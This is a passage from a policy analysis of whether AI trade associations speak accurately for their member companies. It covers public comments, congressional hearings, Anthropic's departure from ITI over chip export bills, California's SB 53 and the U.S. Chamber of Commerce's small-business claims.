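The White House took up several of the commenters' common requests, including AI education, investment in energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised the risk of copyright infringement. Many organisations had also asked for the omitted measures, and even some that favoured faster development saw a need for safeguards. Companies and their associations therefore got more of what they asked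 for than individuals did, but not all of it.

Agreement between the plan and industry is also weak evidence that industry's comments had any effect. The president's order had already made American dominance in AI the goal. The government then requested comments on which actions would sustain that dominance and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. A company that favoured light regulation was therefore agreeing with a premise of the request.

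Preemption, the overriding of state law by national law, shows how hard it is to assign credit for a policy. Under the plan, federal agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award some AI-related funds. The IAPP lists this among the administration's own ideas. Yet Carvão and colleagues had found that OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital investors and the Chamber of Commerce asked the federal government to override state AI laws. The administration and industry may have reached the same view separately, or they may have discussed it in meetings that left no public record.

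### Positions on the EU's AI law

In the European Commission's 2020 consultation, unlike the American request, everyone answered the same fixed questions. Tallberg and colleagues started with 1,216 responses and removed 460 that did not identify the author, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Respondents rated six possible worries about AI, such as discrimination and unexplained decisions, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

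Businesses and their associations averaged 3.92 on the worries, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for NGOs. On the legal requirements, the averages were 4.18, 4.54 and 4.72, which put businesses about half a point below NGOs. The gap between business and other groups was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI industry. The predicted business score on legal requirements fell from about 4.4 where that industry was weakest to about 4.1 where it was strongest. This fits the assumption that businesses favour lighter rules where they have more to gain from AI.

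The questions may have raised the scores. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained in its response that the consultation emphasised concerns more than opportunities. Respondents could also call a requirement important without accepting any particular version of it. For example, the form included a question about clear liability and safety rules, which almost any company would welcome. But in its written remarks, CCIA's European branch opposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault.

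The study cannot show whether associations spoke accurately for their members, because its "business" category combines companies with associations. It also groups unions with public authorities. The Commission's form recorded companies and associations separately, so a new analysis could compare them. Even then, a difference between their averages might only reflect which companies chose to respond.

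### A test for divergence

Broad questions about AI regulation tend to draw agreement, even among people who may disagree about who should test a model or whether a state may set its own rules. In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked a closed meeting, mostly of technology executives, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Everyone present raised a hand, by Schumer's account, reported in the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. *DOCKET* recommends that software summarise public comments provision by provision, and the same approach suits comparisons between an association's positions and those of its members.

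1. Obtain the association's member list as it stood when the association commented.
2. Find the members' own filings on the same docket. This requires some care with names. Tran and colleagues, for instance, had to link Google LLC, Google Inc. and DeepMind. It also means leaving out employees who write for themselves, as Carvão and colleagues did with a Microsoft engineer.
3. Divide the association's comment into separate demands, and record for each member whether its filing agrees, is silent or contradicts.
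4. Check what members did later, for example whether they backed a bill that the association opposed.

Suppose Anthropic, Google, Meta and the software company ServiceNow formed an association to respond to the Action Plan request. It demands that Congress override state AI laws, that the government not limit exports of open model weights (the published numbers that allow anyone to run a model), and that safety testing remain voluntary. The association is imaginary, but the positions in the table are those that Carvão and colleagues found in the four companies' filings.

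| Member | Override state AI laws | No export limits on open weights | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None reported | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| Google | Agrees | None reported | None reported |
| Meta | Agrees | Agrees | None reported |
| ServiceNow | None reported | None reported | Agrees |

The table's twelve cells include four agreements, two contradictions and six cases in which Carvão and colleagues report no position. A real test would use the complete filings, which might supply some of the missing positions. If silence counts as consent, members support the association in ten of the twelve cases, or 83%. The figure is 33% if only stated support counts, and 67% if the silent cases are left out. Anyone who publishes such a figure therefore has to explain how they treated silence.

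A member may stay silent for several reasons. It may agree with the association and see no need to pay for a second letter, as Olson's account of collective action would predict. It may have no interest in the provision, or it may disagree but not want to embarrass an association that helps it on other matters. It may also want the association to make an unpopular demand without having its own name attached, which would be a less innocent division of labour than the one Tran and colleagues describe.

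Deciding whether two positions contradict each other also takes judgement. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", and the table is based on the assumption that these could include open ones. Associations also choose wording that members on both sides can accept. On export controls, the Chamber of Commerce supported targeted limits on adversaries' access to critical technologies but warned against excessive burdens. Anthropic and Meta could each support part of that statement, so a coder who marked both companies as agreeing with it would miss the dispute between them. It is better to record the demand as too vague to test.

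Omissions are easier to notice when a consultation asks fixed questions, because a respondent who skips one leaves a blank. The European form asked fixed questions, as did the British consultation on copyright and AI, which asked people to choose between policy options. In an open request such as the American one, readers can't tell whether a company left a subject out deliberately.

A company's later conduct can sometimes show whether it agreed with its trade association on an issue where it stayed silent. If a company says nothing about a reporting duty that its association opposes, and then publicly supports a law that imposes it, the company probably did not share the association's objection. California's record on SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, allows this check because it lists supporters and opponents. The inference is weaker when much time has passed, since the company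 may have changed its mind. It may also have accepted a mild law in the hope of avoiding a stricter one.

A contradiction does not prove that an association misused its position, since its rules may let a majority decide. But the association should not tell officials that its members are united.

The test works best for large companies, which file their own comments. Most small firms never do, so the table for an association with thousands of small members would be almost empty. Union members and job applicants seldom file comments either, so the comparison for them has to use ballots or surveys.

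Carvão and colleagues made a rougher comparison of this kind. They read comments from six industry associations and observed that these tended to reflect the views of established technology companies rather than the stronger opposition to regulation among venture capital investors. This would matter to a start-up that belonged to one of the associations. But the researchers did not check the membership lists, and venture capital investors are not start-ups, so the finding gives a reason to run the test but cannot replace it.

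### How committees choose witnesses

Congressional committees invite their witnesses, and *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the procedure in the House. The committee's chair, a member of the majority party, usually announces the hearing at least a week ahead. If most of the committee's minority members ask before the hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day. Some committees treat this right as satisfied once the minority has called a single witness. The minority-witness rule does not require a committee to hear from the people a bill would affect.

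Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. In the text she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists all 21 witnesses. Eight of them worked for technology companies at the time, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and she classes two academics partly as industry. Three more had previously worked in the industry. Two witnesses led trade associations, the News Media Alliance and the National Association of Broadcasters, and no witness came from a union.

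On this count, the technology industry was easily the largest group, but Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it is too strong. Some of those with industry backgrounds had also come to criticise it. The sample is also small, at six hearings of one subcommittee. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 AI hearings in 2023 alone. The absence of unions from the six hearings does not mean that Congress never heard from them.

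Leach also sorted passages of testimony by theme. She found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead in order to protect American values. In one of her examples, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer among AI's productive uses without saying that current systems could not do it.

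She argues that senators took such ideas from industry. Her cancer example supports this, but another does not. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and she quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally testified, and each man may have picked up the common phrase on his own. Her evidence shows that witnesses and senators used similar language more clearly than it shows who influenced whom.

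The testimony also includes claims made on behalf of groups that had no one present to contest them. Altman asked senators not to let a new law stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers. The other two witnesses that day were an IBM executive and an emeritus professor, so no small AI company could say whether it wanted the protection Altman described.

### What House witnesses must disclose

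House witnesses who are not appearing for a government must attach a curriculum vitae and certain disclosures to their written statements. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must list the amount and source of any federal grants or contracts, and any grants, contracts or payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they serve as a director, officer, adviser or similar fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

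The committee should post the statement 24 hours before the testimony where practicable, and no later than one day after it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, the House readopted its standing rules with some amendments on 3 January 2025. They remain in force until a new Congress meets in January 2027. The rules do not bind the Senate, so they did not apply to the hearings that Leach studied.

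The rule does not mention private money. For example, if an association receives $10 million a year from three AI companies and has a $50,000 federal grant to train workers in AI, its president must disclose the grant but not the $10 million when she testifies about AI and jobs. If she also sits on the board of one of the companies, she must disclose the seat. A charity that depends on one foundation does not have to name the foundation, so the rule treats business groups and their critics alike in this respect.

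Witnesses decide for themselves which payments relate to the hearing's subject. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, examined how think tanks complied with an earlier version of the rule and concluded that self-reporting left a loophole. Committees are responsible for enforcing the rule and may set stricter requirements than the House does, as long as these are consistent with House rules. The Natural Resources Committee, for example, also asks witnesses about their lawsuits involving the federal government. Another committee could similarly ask about private funding.

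### What questioning adds

Commenters choose what to discuss in their filings, but committee members choose the topics at a hearing. In the House, each member has five minutes to question each witness, and a committee may allow selected members or its staff to continue for up to an hour, divided equally between the parties. A member can therefore ask about a provision that a company didn't address in its filing.

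At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to raise the minimum age for the company's Bing chatbot to 18 and to verify users' ages. Axios' *Lawmakers plug away at AI legislative work* (2023) reports that Smith declined to commit to either. The hearing put on record that Microsoft had been asked directly and had made no promise, whereas a written comment on AI and children could have described the company's safety measures at length without mentioning either idea. Smith's answer does not prove that Microsoft opposed the changes, because an executive may reasonably refuse to change a product in the middle of a hearing.

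Questioning can also reveal things that a company would omit from its own filings. Witnesses at the last hearing Leach studied included former employees of AI companies. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* describes how one of them, Margaret Mitchell, compared an AI system to a cake that the public receives without learning what the ingredients were, how the makers mixed them or who tasted the result. The write-up concludes that outside experts should test systems before and after release. Former employees can describe practices they saw, but, like the company, they do not speak for their former colleagues.

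Five minutes of questioning is too short for some answers, and a practised witness can use up much of that time. Members of Congress therefore often send written questions after the hearing, and the committee may publish the replies with the transcript. Witnesses have time to look up the facts for a written reply, so they have less excuse for leaving them out. If an association's president has testified that "our members" oppose mandatory testing, a member of Congress can ask for the membership list, the date the board approved the position, and the names of any companies that objected.

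## When do trade associations depart from their member companies?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publicly objected to its trade association's position on chip exports and resigned. The association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), is a Washington group of large technology companies. A week earlier, it had asked the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence policy bill. Anthropic supports all three, Axios' *Scoop* reported.

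Disagreements between companies and their trade associations rarely leave a clear record, because companies usually argue with an association in private or stay silent while it takes a position for them.

### Three bills on chip exports

Supporters of the bills want to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China's military and AI developers. The table draws on Axios and a summary by American Compass, a conservative policy group that favours the bills.

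| Bill | What it would do | Vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Write existing limits on the most advanced chips into law, and make the Commerce Department notify Congress and allow time for review before it licenses sales of other sensitive chips to adversaries | 42–2 (21 January 2026) |
| Chip Security Act | Require technology that verifies the location of advanced AI chips, to expose smuggling | 42–0 (26 March 2026) |
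| MATCH Act | Press US allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China as the United States does | 36–8 (22 April 2026) |

For years both parties in Congress agreed on restricting China's access to AI chips. Khawam writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) that the Trump administration upended that agreement and has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, some sales to China. The White House opposes the three bills, according to Semafor. On 3 December, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

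ITI argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets. It called the review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity", although the bill's drafters had already cut it from two years to 18 months. Flynn made ITI's case against chip tracking in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, arguing that foreign customers would trust American technology less and buy elsewhere. Supporters reply that the current controls need to be written into law to last.

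ITI's member companies have different amounts to lose from tighter controls. Nvidia would lose sales. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese AI developers, so the controls would do it little harm and may help it. Anthropic cites national security as its reason for supporting them, but they also suit its commercial interest. Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic.

### What "broad consensus" means

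ITI, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, told Axios that Anthropic had left because of "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against the bills. It said its membership was "aligned" in believing that the bills would undermine American technology.

"Consensus" cannot mean unanimity here, because a member disagreed strongly enough to resign. The International Organization for Standardization defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned, and says it need not imply unanimity. Under that definition, ITI's claim depends on whether a leading AI developer is an important part of an association that speaks on AI. Those who think it is would say that ITI had a large majority but no consensus.

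A large majority of ITI's roughly 80 members may well have supported the letter. Anthropic's resignation is consistent with every other member supporting it, but also with a dozen companies that care about chip sales pressing for it while the rest, which make printers or accounting software, raised no objection. The statement that Axios quoted included no count of members for or against. The resignation also made "aligned" a more accurate description of the membership, because Anthropic had disagreed.

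A year earlier, ITI had described how it represents its members in a letter to the leaders of Congress. ITI (2025) wrote "on behalf of ITI's 80 member companies", but explained in a footnote that it was "a consensus-driven organization" and that the letter reflected members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company". A company that disagrees can therefore say that the letter never claimed to state its view, although a member of Congress who reads only the opening line will probably assume that all 80 companies support the letter.

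ITI's account of its membership also changes with its audience. In April, Oxman (2026), ITI's president, told a House committee studying semiconductors that the association's 80 companies covered "every facet of the semiconductor ecosystem". *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), prepared for a Senate hearing on AI in June, described them as 80 companies driving the nation's AI development and adoption. Both descriptions can be true, since some members make chips and others build models. But chipmakers and model builders can have conflicting interests on export controls, and a committee would not have learned this from either description.

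### Was the split already visible?

The disagreement was already public in 2025. In its comments on the AI Action Plan that March, Anthropic urged the White House to "strengthen export controls on computational resources" and named Nvidia's H20, a chip then on sale in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

Nvidia had taken the opposite view in January. The outgoing Biden administration had just proposed its "diffusion" rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Nvidia called the restrictions "unprecedented and misguided", according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*. OpenAI took a middle position in its Action Plan filing. It proposed keeping the tiers and continuing to shut China out, but moving more countries into the top tier so that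 American companies could sell to them.

ITI's letter of September 2025 was closer to Nvidia's position. It opposed the Chip Security Act as then drafted and asked Congress to support a study of location tracking instead. It also opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries such as China. Three days earlier, the chip makers' own association, SIA, had asked Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, writing that the act's requirements would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce" (SIA 2025).

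Two of the largest chip buyers took the other side on the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft supported the bill publicly and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Four months later, Reuters listed Amazon as an ITI member. If Amazon was already a member in September, ITI's "collective opinions" on the bill did not include the view of one of its biggest members. Amazon did not resign, and Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill.

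Anthropic was also open about its view. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Senator Elizabeth Warren in February 2026, on the day she announced a bipartisan bill to ban sales of certain AI chips to China. A conflict over the Chip Security Act was predictable from the company's statements and ITI's 2025 letter. The letter does not show when Anthropic joined ITI or whether it had tried to change the association's position from inside.

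The two sides did agree on one thing, more money to enforce export controls. ITI backed a proposed $122 million budget increase for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces those controls. Anthropic had also asked for more enforcement funding. ITI's letter therefore included a position that both Nvidia and Anthropic could support, alongside the demands on which they differed.

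### California's SB 53

SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The fullest record of who supported the bill is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

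Anthropic was the only major AI developer listed as a supporter, alongside unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations. Five organisations opposed the bill outright, including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more opposed it unless the legislature amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, the Insights Association and TechNet, a national network of technology executives. The summary at the start of the analysis names only five of these nine opponents, so it is safer to rely on the register at the end.

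All nine registered opponents were associations. No AI company registered opposition in its own name, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear in the register on either side.

The staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only late the previous week. The positions of organisations listed only by name may therefore be out of date. But the California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet had read the new text and still objected to it. Their joint letter, which the staff quoted at length, discusses the bill "as amended September 5th". The table compares that letter with Anthropic's.

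| Provision | Anthropic | California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | In favour, because smaller companies should not carry unnecessary burdens | Against, because a small developer can also build a dangerous model |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from models that a developer uses internally | In favour | Consider reports every three months unnecessary and want stronger protection for the contents |
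| Special protection for whistleblowers | In favour | Against, because existing law already covers them |
| Fines of up to $1 million | In favour of financial penalties | Consider the sum excessive for paperwork errors and want at least 60 days to correct a breach |

The two letters conflict on specific provisions, which is better evidence of disagreement than a difference in tone would be. Both cited a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Anthropic cited the report's principle of "trust but verify", and the associations cited its caution against thresholds based on a developer's size.

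This was a split between an association and its member only if Anthropic belonged to the association at the time. TechNet announced Anthropic as a new member in a statement that also welcomed the payments company Block. On TechNet's *Member Announcements* page, that statement comes before the one about Cohere and the chip maker TSMC, which Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) dates to 1 October 2024. Anthropic had therefore joined at least eleven months before the SB 53 hearing. The announcement doesn't show whether Anthropic was still a member in September 2025, but if it was, TechNet was asking for changes to provisions that one of its own members had praised. The other eight associations' disagreement with Anthropic would be a split only if Anthropic belonged to them too.

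The difference may also have been partly tactical. "Oppose unless amended" is a bargaining position, and lawmakers had already made large concessions to opponents by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. A developer could sincerely support the final bill and still benefit from an association that had spent the summer resisting earlier versions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

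OpenAI had joined TechNet even before Anthropic did, but its absence from the register does not show whether it agreed with TechNet's letter.

### Positions that members leave to an association

Sometimes an association says what its members would rather not say themselves. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters pointed to the number of state proposals. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* put the number at 600 in the previous year, about 100 of which became law. INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied the Senate to keep the ban. When the Financial Times reported on the campaign that June, large members declined to comment.

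A refusal to comment is weak evidence of what a company wants. Google's and Meta's filings on the AI Action Plan three months earlier are better evidence, and both asked the federal government to override state AI laws. The companies had not necessarily asked for a ten-year ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones. But INCOMPAS was pursuing an aim they had already put in writing, so the episode looks more like delegation than a departure from its members. The association took the criticism for an unpopular demand, and the companies could disown its details. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

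Large companies sometimes put their own names to a deregulatory proposal. Later in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries, including Meta and Microsoft as well as the trade associations INCOMPAS, ITI and TechNet. Google, Amazon and OpenAI are not on it. The list does not show where those three stood, because a company can belong to a listed association without endorsing the framework itself.

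The link between a group and a company is even looser when the money comes from the company's executives. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It campaigns against strict state regulation of AI, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI has said that no outside political group speaks for it. That is legally correct, because Brockman's donations are personal and a super PAC has donors rather than member companies. But candidates may assume that the group reflects OpenAI's wishes, and OpenAI can benefit from that assumption without having to defend what the group says. The best way to check OpenAI's position is to look at its own record on the bills in question.

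### A comparison with climate policy

Researchers and investors have studied differences between companies and their trade associations for much longer in climate policy than in AI policy, and have developed two ways to measure them.

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, scores companies and associations separately. Its analysts collect evidence such as consultation responses, executives' speeches and regulatory filings, and sort it by policy question. They score each item from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive) against a benchmark drawn from climate science and government proposals, and combine the scores into a grade. If a car maker scores +2 on a carbon tax and +1 on fuel standards, while its association scores −1 and 0, their averages are 1.5 and −0.5, two points apart on a four-point scale.

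A company can also review its own memberships, usually because shareholders have asked it to. In 2019 the oil company Shell compared its positions on climate subjects such as the Paris Agreement and carbon pricing with those of 19 industry associations. It found itself aligned with nine, partly misaligned with nine, and materially misaligned with one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, which it then left.

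By its own count, Shell disagreed to some degree with ten of its 19 associations and resigned from one. Shell had reasons to understate its disagreements, so the true number may have been higher. If technology companies behave similarly, most of those that disagree with an association will stay in it, so Anthropic's exit from ITI is a poor guide to how often members and associations differ on AI.

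InfluenceMap's method is more independent but harder to apply to AI policy. Analysts can judge a climate position by whether it helps to limit warming, which is a widely accepted goal, but AI policy has no equivalent. Anthropic and ITI both say they want American leadership in AI, yet they disagree about whether selling chips abroad promotes it. An analyst of AI lobbying would do better to score positions on the text of particular bills, as the provision-by-provision test does, than to rank companies from obstructive to helpful. Averages can also hide disagreement, because a company that supports one bill and opposes another gets the same score as an association with the opposite views.

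An AI company could easily copy Shell's approach by publishing an annual list of the trade associations it belongs to, the bills on which it disagreed with them, and what it did about each disagreement. Anthropic's resignation made one such disagreement public.

### Why companies accept it

Companies join trade associations knowing that the group will sometimes take positions they dislike. Axios wrote in 2024 that as companies grow, they look to such groups for backing and for help in stopping legislation they oppose. A company that cares about ten bills and gets its way on eight may reasonably accept the other two. If every member could veto every letter, ITI's only position on chips would have been that the enforcement agency needed more money.

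Members also gain protection, as Anthropic found in the months before it left ITI. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. On 4 March ITI wrote to the Pentagon that it was concerned about the use of such a designation "in response to a procurement dispute". Reuters reported in *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) that the letter did not name Anthropic and that ITI's members included OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

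ITI, TechNet, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association then supported Anthropic in court. Their first brief, TechNet's *Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner's Motion* (2026), asked the judges to suspend the designation. It described contractors that could not tell whether the order covered code Claude had already written for their products. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its suppliers no comparable period.

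A contractor making that argument alone would have taken a serious risk. It would have had to accuse its largest customer of breaking the law, and admit that its own products contained the work of a company that customer had just blacklisted. The four associations could describe the problem without identifying anyone who had it. In a second brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the government appeared to be retaliating against Anthropic for its views, and that the harm reached the whole industry. But a panel of the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

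This defence of joint speech is strong, but it justifies some uses better than others. Contractors who fear losing government work for criticising the government have a good reason to stay anonymous. A company that lets INCOMPAS run an unpopular lobbying campaign for it may only be avoiding criticism from its customers and employees, who have a fair claim to know what the company is lobbying for.

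Judges can decide whether the Pentagon followed the required procedure without knowing how many companies approved the associations' brief, because the soundness of the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Congress can't check "our membership is aligned" that way, because the claim is about the members themselves. An association could make such claims more reliable and still protect its members by reporting numbers without names, for example that 50 companies supported a letter, two opposed it and the rest took no position.

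## Who speaks for small businesses and start-ups?

Anthropic has its own lobbyists, so it could leave its trade association and still be heard in Washington. A shop with six employees usually has none, so officials learn what it thinks about AI mainly from organisations that mention small firms. Many do, partly because politicians sympathise more readily with small firms than with large ones. Tom Donohue, who led the U.S. Chamber of Commerce from 1997 to 2021, told a tobacco executive soon after taking over that small firms "provide the foot soldiers, and often the political cover" for what big companies want. Chamber of Commerce Watch, a site critical of the Chamber, quotes the remark from a 2012 article in The Economist. The remark explains why a business group might mention small firms, but we can judge whether the Chamber's positions on AI suit them only by looking at what it requests.

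### What "three million businesses" counts

The Chamber told Colorado's attorney general that it represents the interests of more than three million businesses. Mother Jones' *The Chamber's Numbers Game* (2009) challenged an earlier version of that claim, and a day later the Chamber cut its stated membership from 3 million to 300,000. The larger number most likely came from the membership of 2,800 state and local chambers, according to Mother Jones' *US Chamber Shrinks Membership 90%* (2009). Many of these chambers pay dues to the national Chamber, but it does not control them, and the dues give them no say in electing its leaders.

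The Chamber replied that it had always used two figures, 300,000 direct members and 3 million "federation members", and that it was hardly to blame if journalists dropped the distinction. In response, Mother Jones (2009) quoted a Chamber spokesman who had recently said, "We have over 3 million members." By the Chamber's figures, nine in ten of those businesses were not direct members.

Today's wording is more careful, because a group can represent the interests of a firm that never joined it. An official should therefore read the three million as the number of firms the Chamber aims to speak for, not as evidence that those firms approved a letter about AI.

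Company executives make up most of the Chamber's board, and large companies supply much of its money. The Economist reported that only a quarter of America's thousand largest companies belonged when Donohue arrived, but that by 2012 most did, and they paid generously. US law does not require the Chamber to publish who gives what. In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced a gift of $100 million from one unnamed individual, the largest in its history. Its equivalent would be about $333 from each of 300,000 members. The Chamber said the money would support a general campaign for free enterprise, so the gift has no known link to AI.

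Small firms have a channel inside the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, its Small Business Council. Council members went to Congress in October 2026 to describe how AI helps their companies, according to the Chamber's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026). One member, Hrag Kalebjian, runs a coffee roastery in San Francisco and used ChatGPT to help design a system that sprays water on beans to stop static. Owners like him can give Congress first-hand knowledge that lobbyists lack. But an owner who thinks the Chamber is wrong about AI rules is unlikely to go on such a trip.

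### The survey behind the New York testimony

The Chamber also relies on surveys. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills, most of which the Chamber opposed or wanted to narrow. In written testimony, Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at the Chamber, said that most small businesses in New York were worried about having to comply with a "patchwork" of state laws on AI and privacy. Tomkowitz cited the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), a survey that the Chamber had published three days before the hearing.

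For the previous edition, the Chamber's polling partner, Teneo Research, questioned 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees between 6 and 26 June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). That limit includes companies with 200 staff and a legal department as well as corner shops. Crenshaw, who heads the Chamber's technology centre, reported that 65% of small businesses were concerned that conflicting state and local AI laws would raise litigation and compliance costs.

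Most owners would say that rising costs and conflicting laws concern them, but that answer doesn't show whether they would prefer one strict national law, one lenient law or no law at all. A fairer question would offer a choice, for example between a cheaper AI hiring tool and one whose maker had to disclose its known faults.

The New York figure is also less certain than a national one. The state has about 6% of the US population, so if the 2026 survey was as large as the previous one and did not recruit extra firms there, about 230 of the firms surveyed were in New York. Even a random sample of 230 has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a narrow majority in the survey could be a minority in the state.

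The 2025 sample appears far from random. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), 58% of small firms reported using generative AI. At about the same time, the U.S. Census Bureau found that roughly 9% of firms of all sizes used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau's question was narrower, which explains some of the gap. But 38% of restaurants in the Chamber's survey also reported using cryptocurrency, which is surprisingly high even if it counts only owners who already knew about cryptocurrency. The survey probably reached unusually keen users of new technology, who have the most to lose from limits on it.

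Tomkowitz cited no survey result on any of the ten bills. One of them would have required independent validation of AI systems before anyone could sell or deploy them. A developer would bear much of the cost of validation, while a small shop that buys the system might welcome the check.

### Buyers and sellers in Colorado

Among small firms using AI in the Chamber's 2025 survey, 63% relied mostly or entirely on tools that other companies had built, 8% relied mostly or entirely on their own, and the rest used both. Rules that burden developers can therefore help most small firms, which may be worse off if those rules are relaxed.

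*Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber's September submission on the state's draft rules, twice cites small businesses as a reason for a change. Crenshaw warned that they might have to abandon AI tools or leave Colorado, and that those with few staff would struggle to provide an independent reviewer when a rejected person asked for human review. The submission's other examples are of much larger companies, such as employers with thousands of applicants.

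The table compares the Chamber's requests in September and October with those of other groups. The consumer groups' requests come from EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), filed in July, before a draft existed. The unions' requests come from a Senate committee hearing on the bill in the spring, reported in *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) by The Sum & Substance, a news site that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes.

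| Subject | U.S. Chamber | Consumer groups and unions | Effect on a small firm that buys AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to correct a violation | Count only systemic or uncorrected faults as "knowing" or "repeated" | Unions: abolish the 60-day right to correct. Consumer groups: allow it rarely and set an end date | The Chamber's version protects a firm that makes an honest mistake |
| Sources of a rejected person's data | Give categories, such as "public records" | Consumer groups: disclose the specific data used | The Chamber's version saves tracing and also keeps suppliers' names confidential |
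| The AI's score or ranking | Describe the data behind it and withhold the score | Consumer groups: explain what the system assessed and how much weight each item had | The Chamber's version mainly protects the developer's model |
| General-purpose chatbots | A developer keeps its exemption if a customer uses the chatbot for hiring and the developer did not intend that | Consumer groups: apply the law whenever a chatbot produces a score for such a decision | The Chamber's version leaves the customer with the duties |
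| Risk assessment before use | No request in September | Consumer groups: require one | Adds a cost, unless the developer does most of the work |

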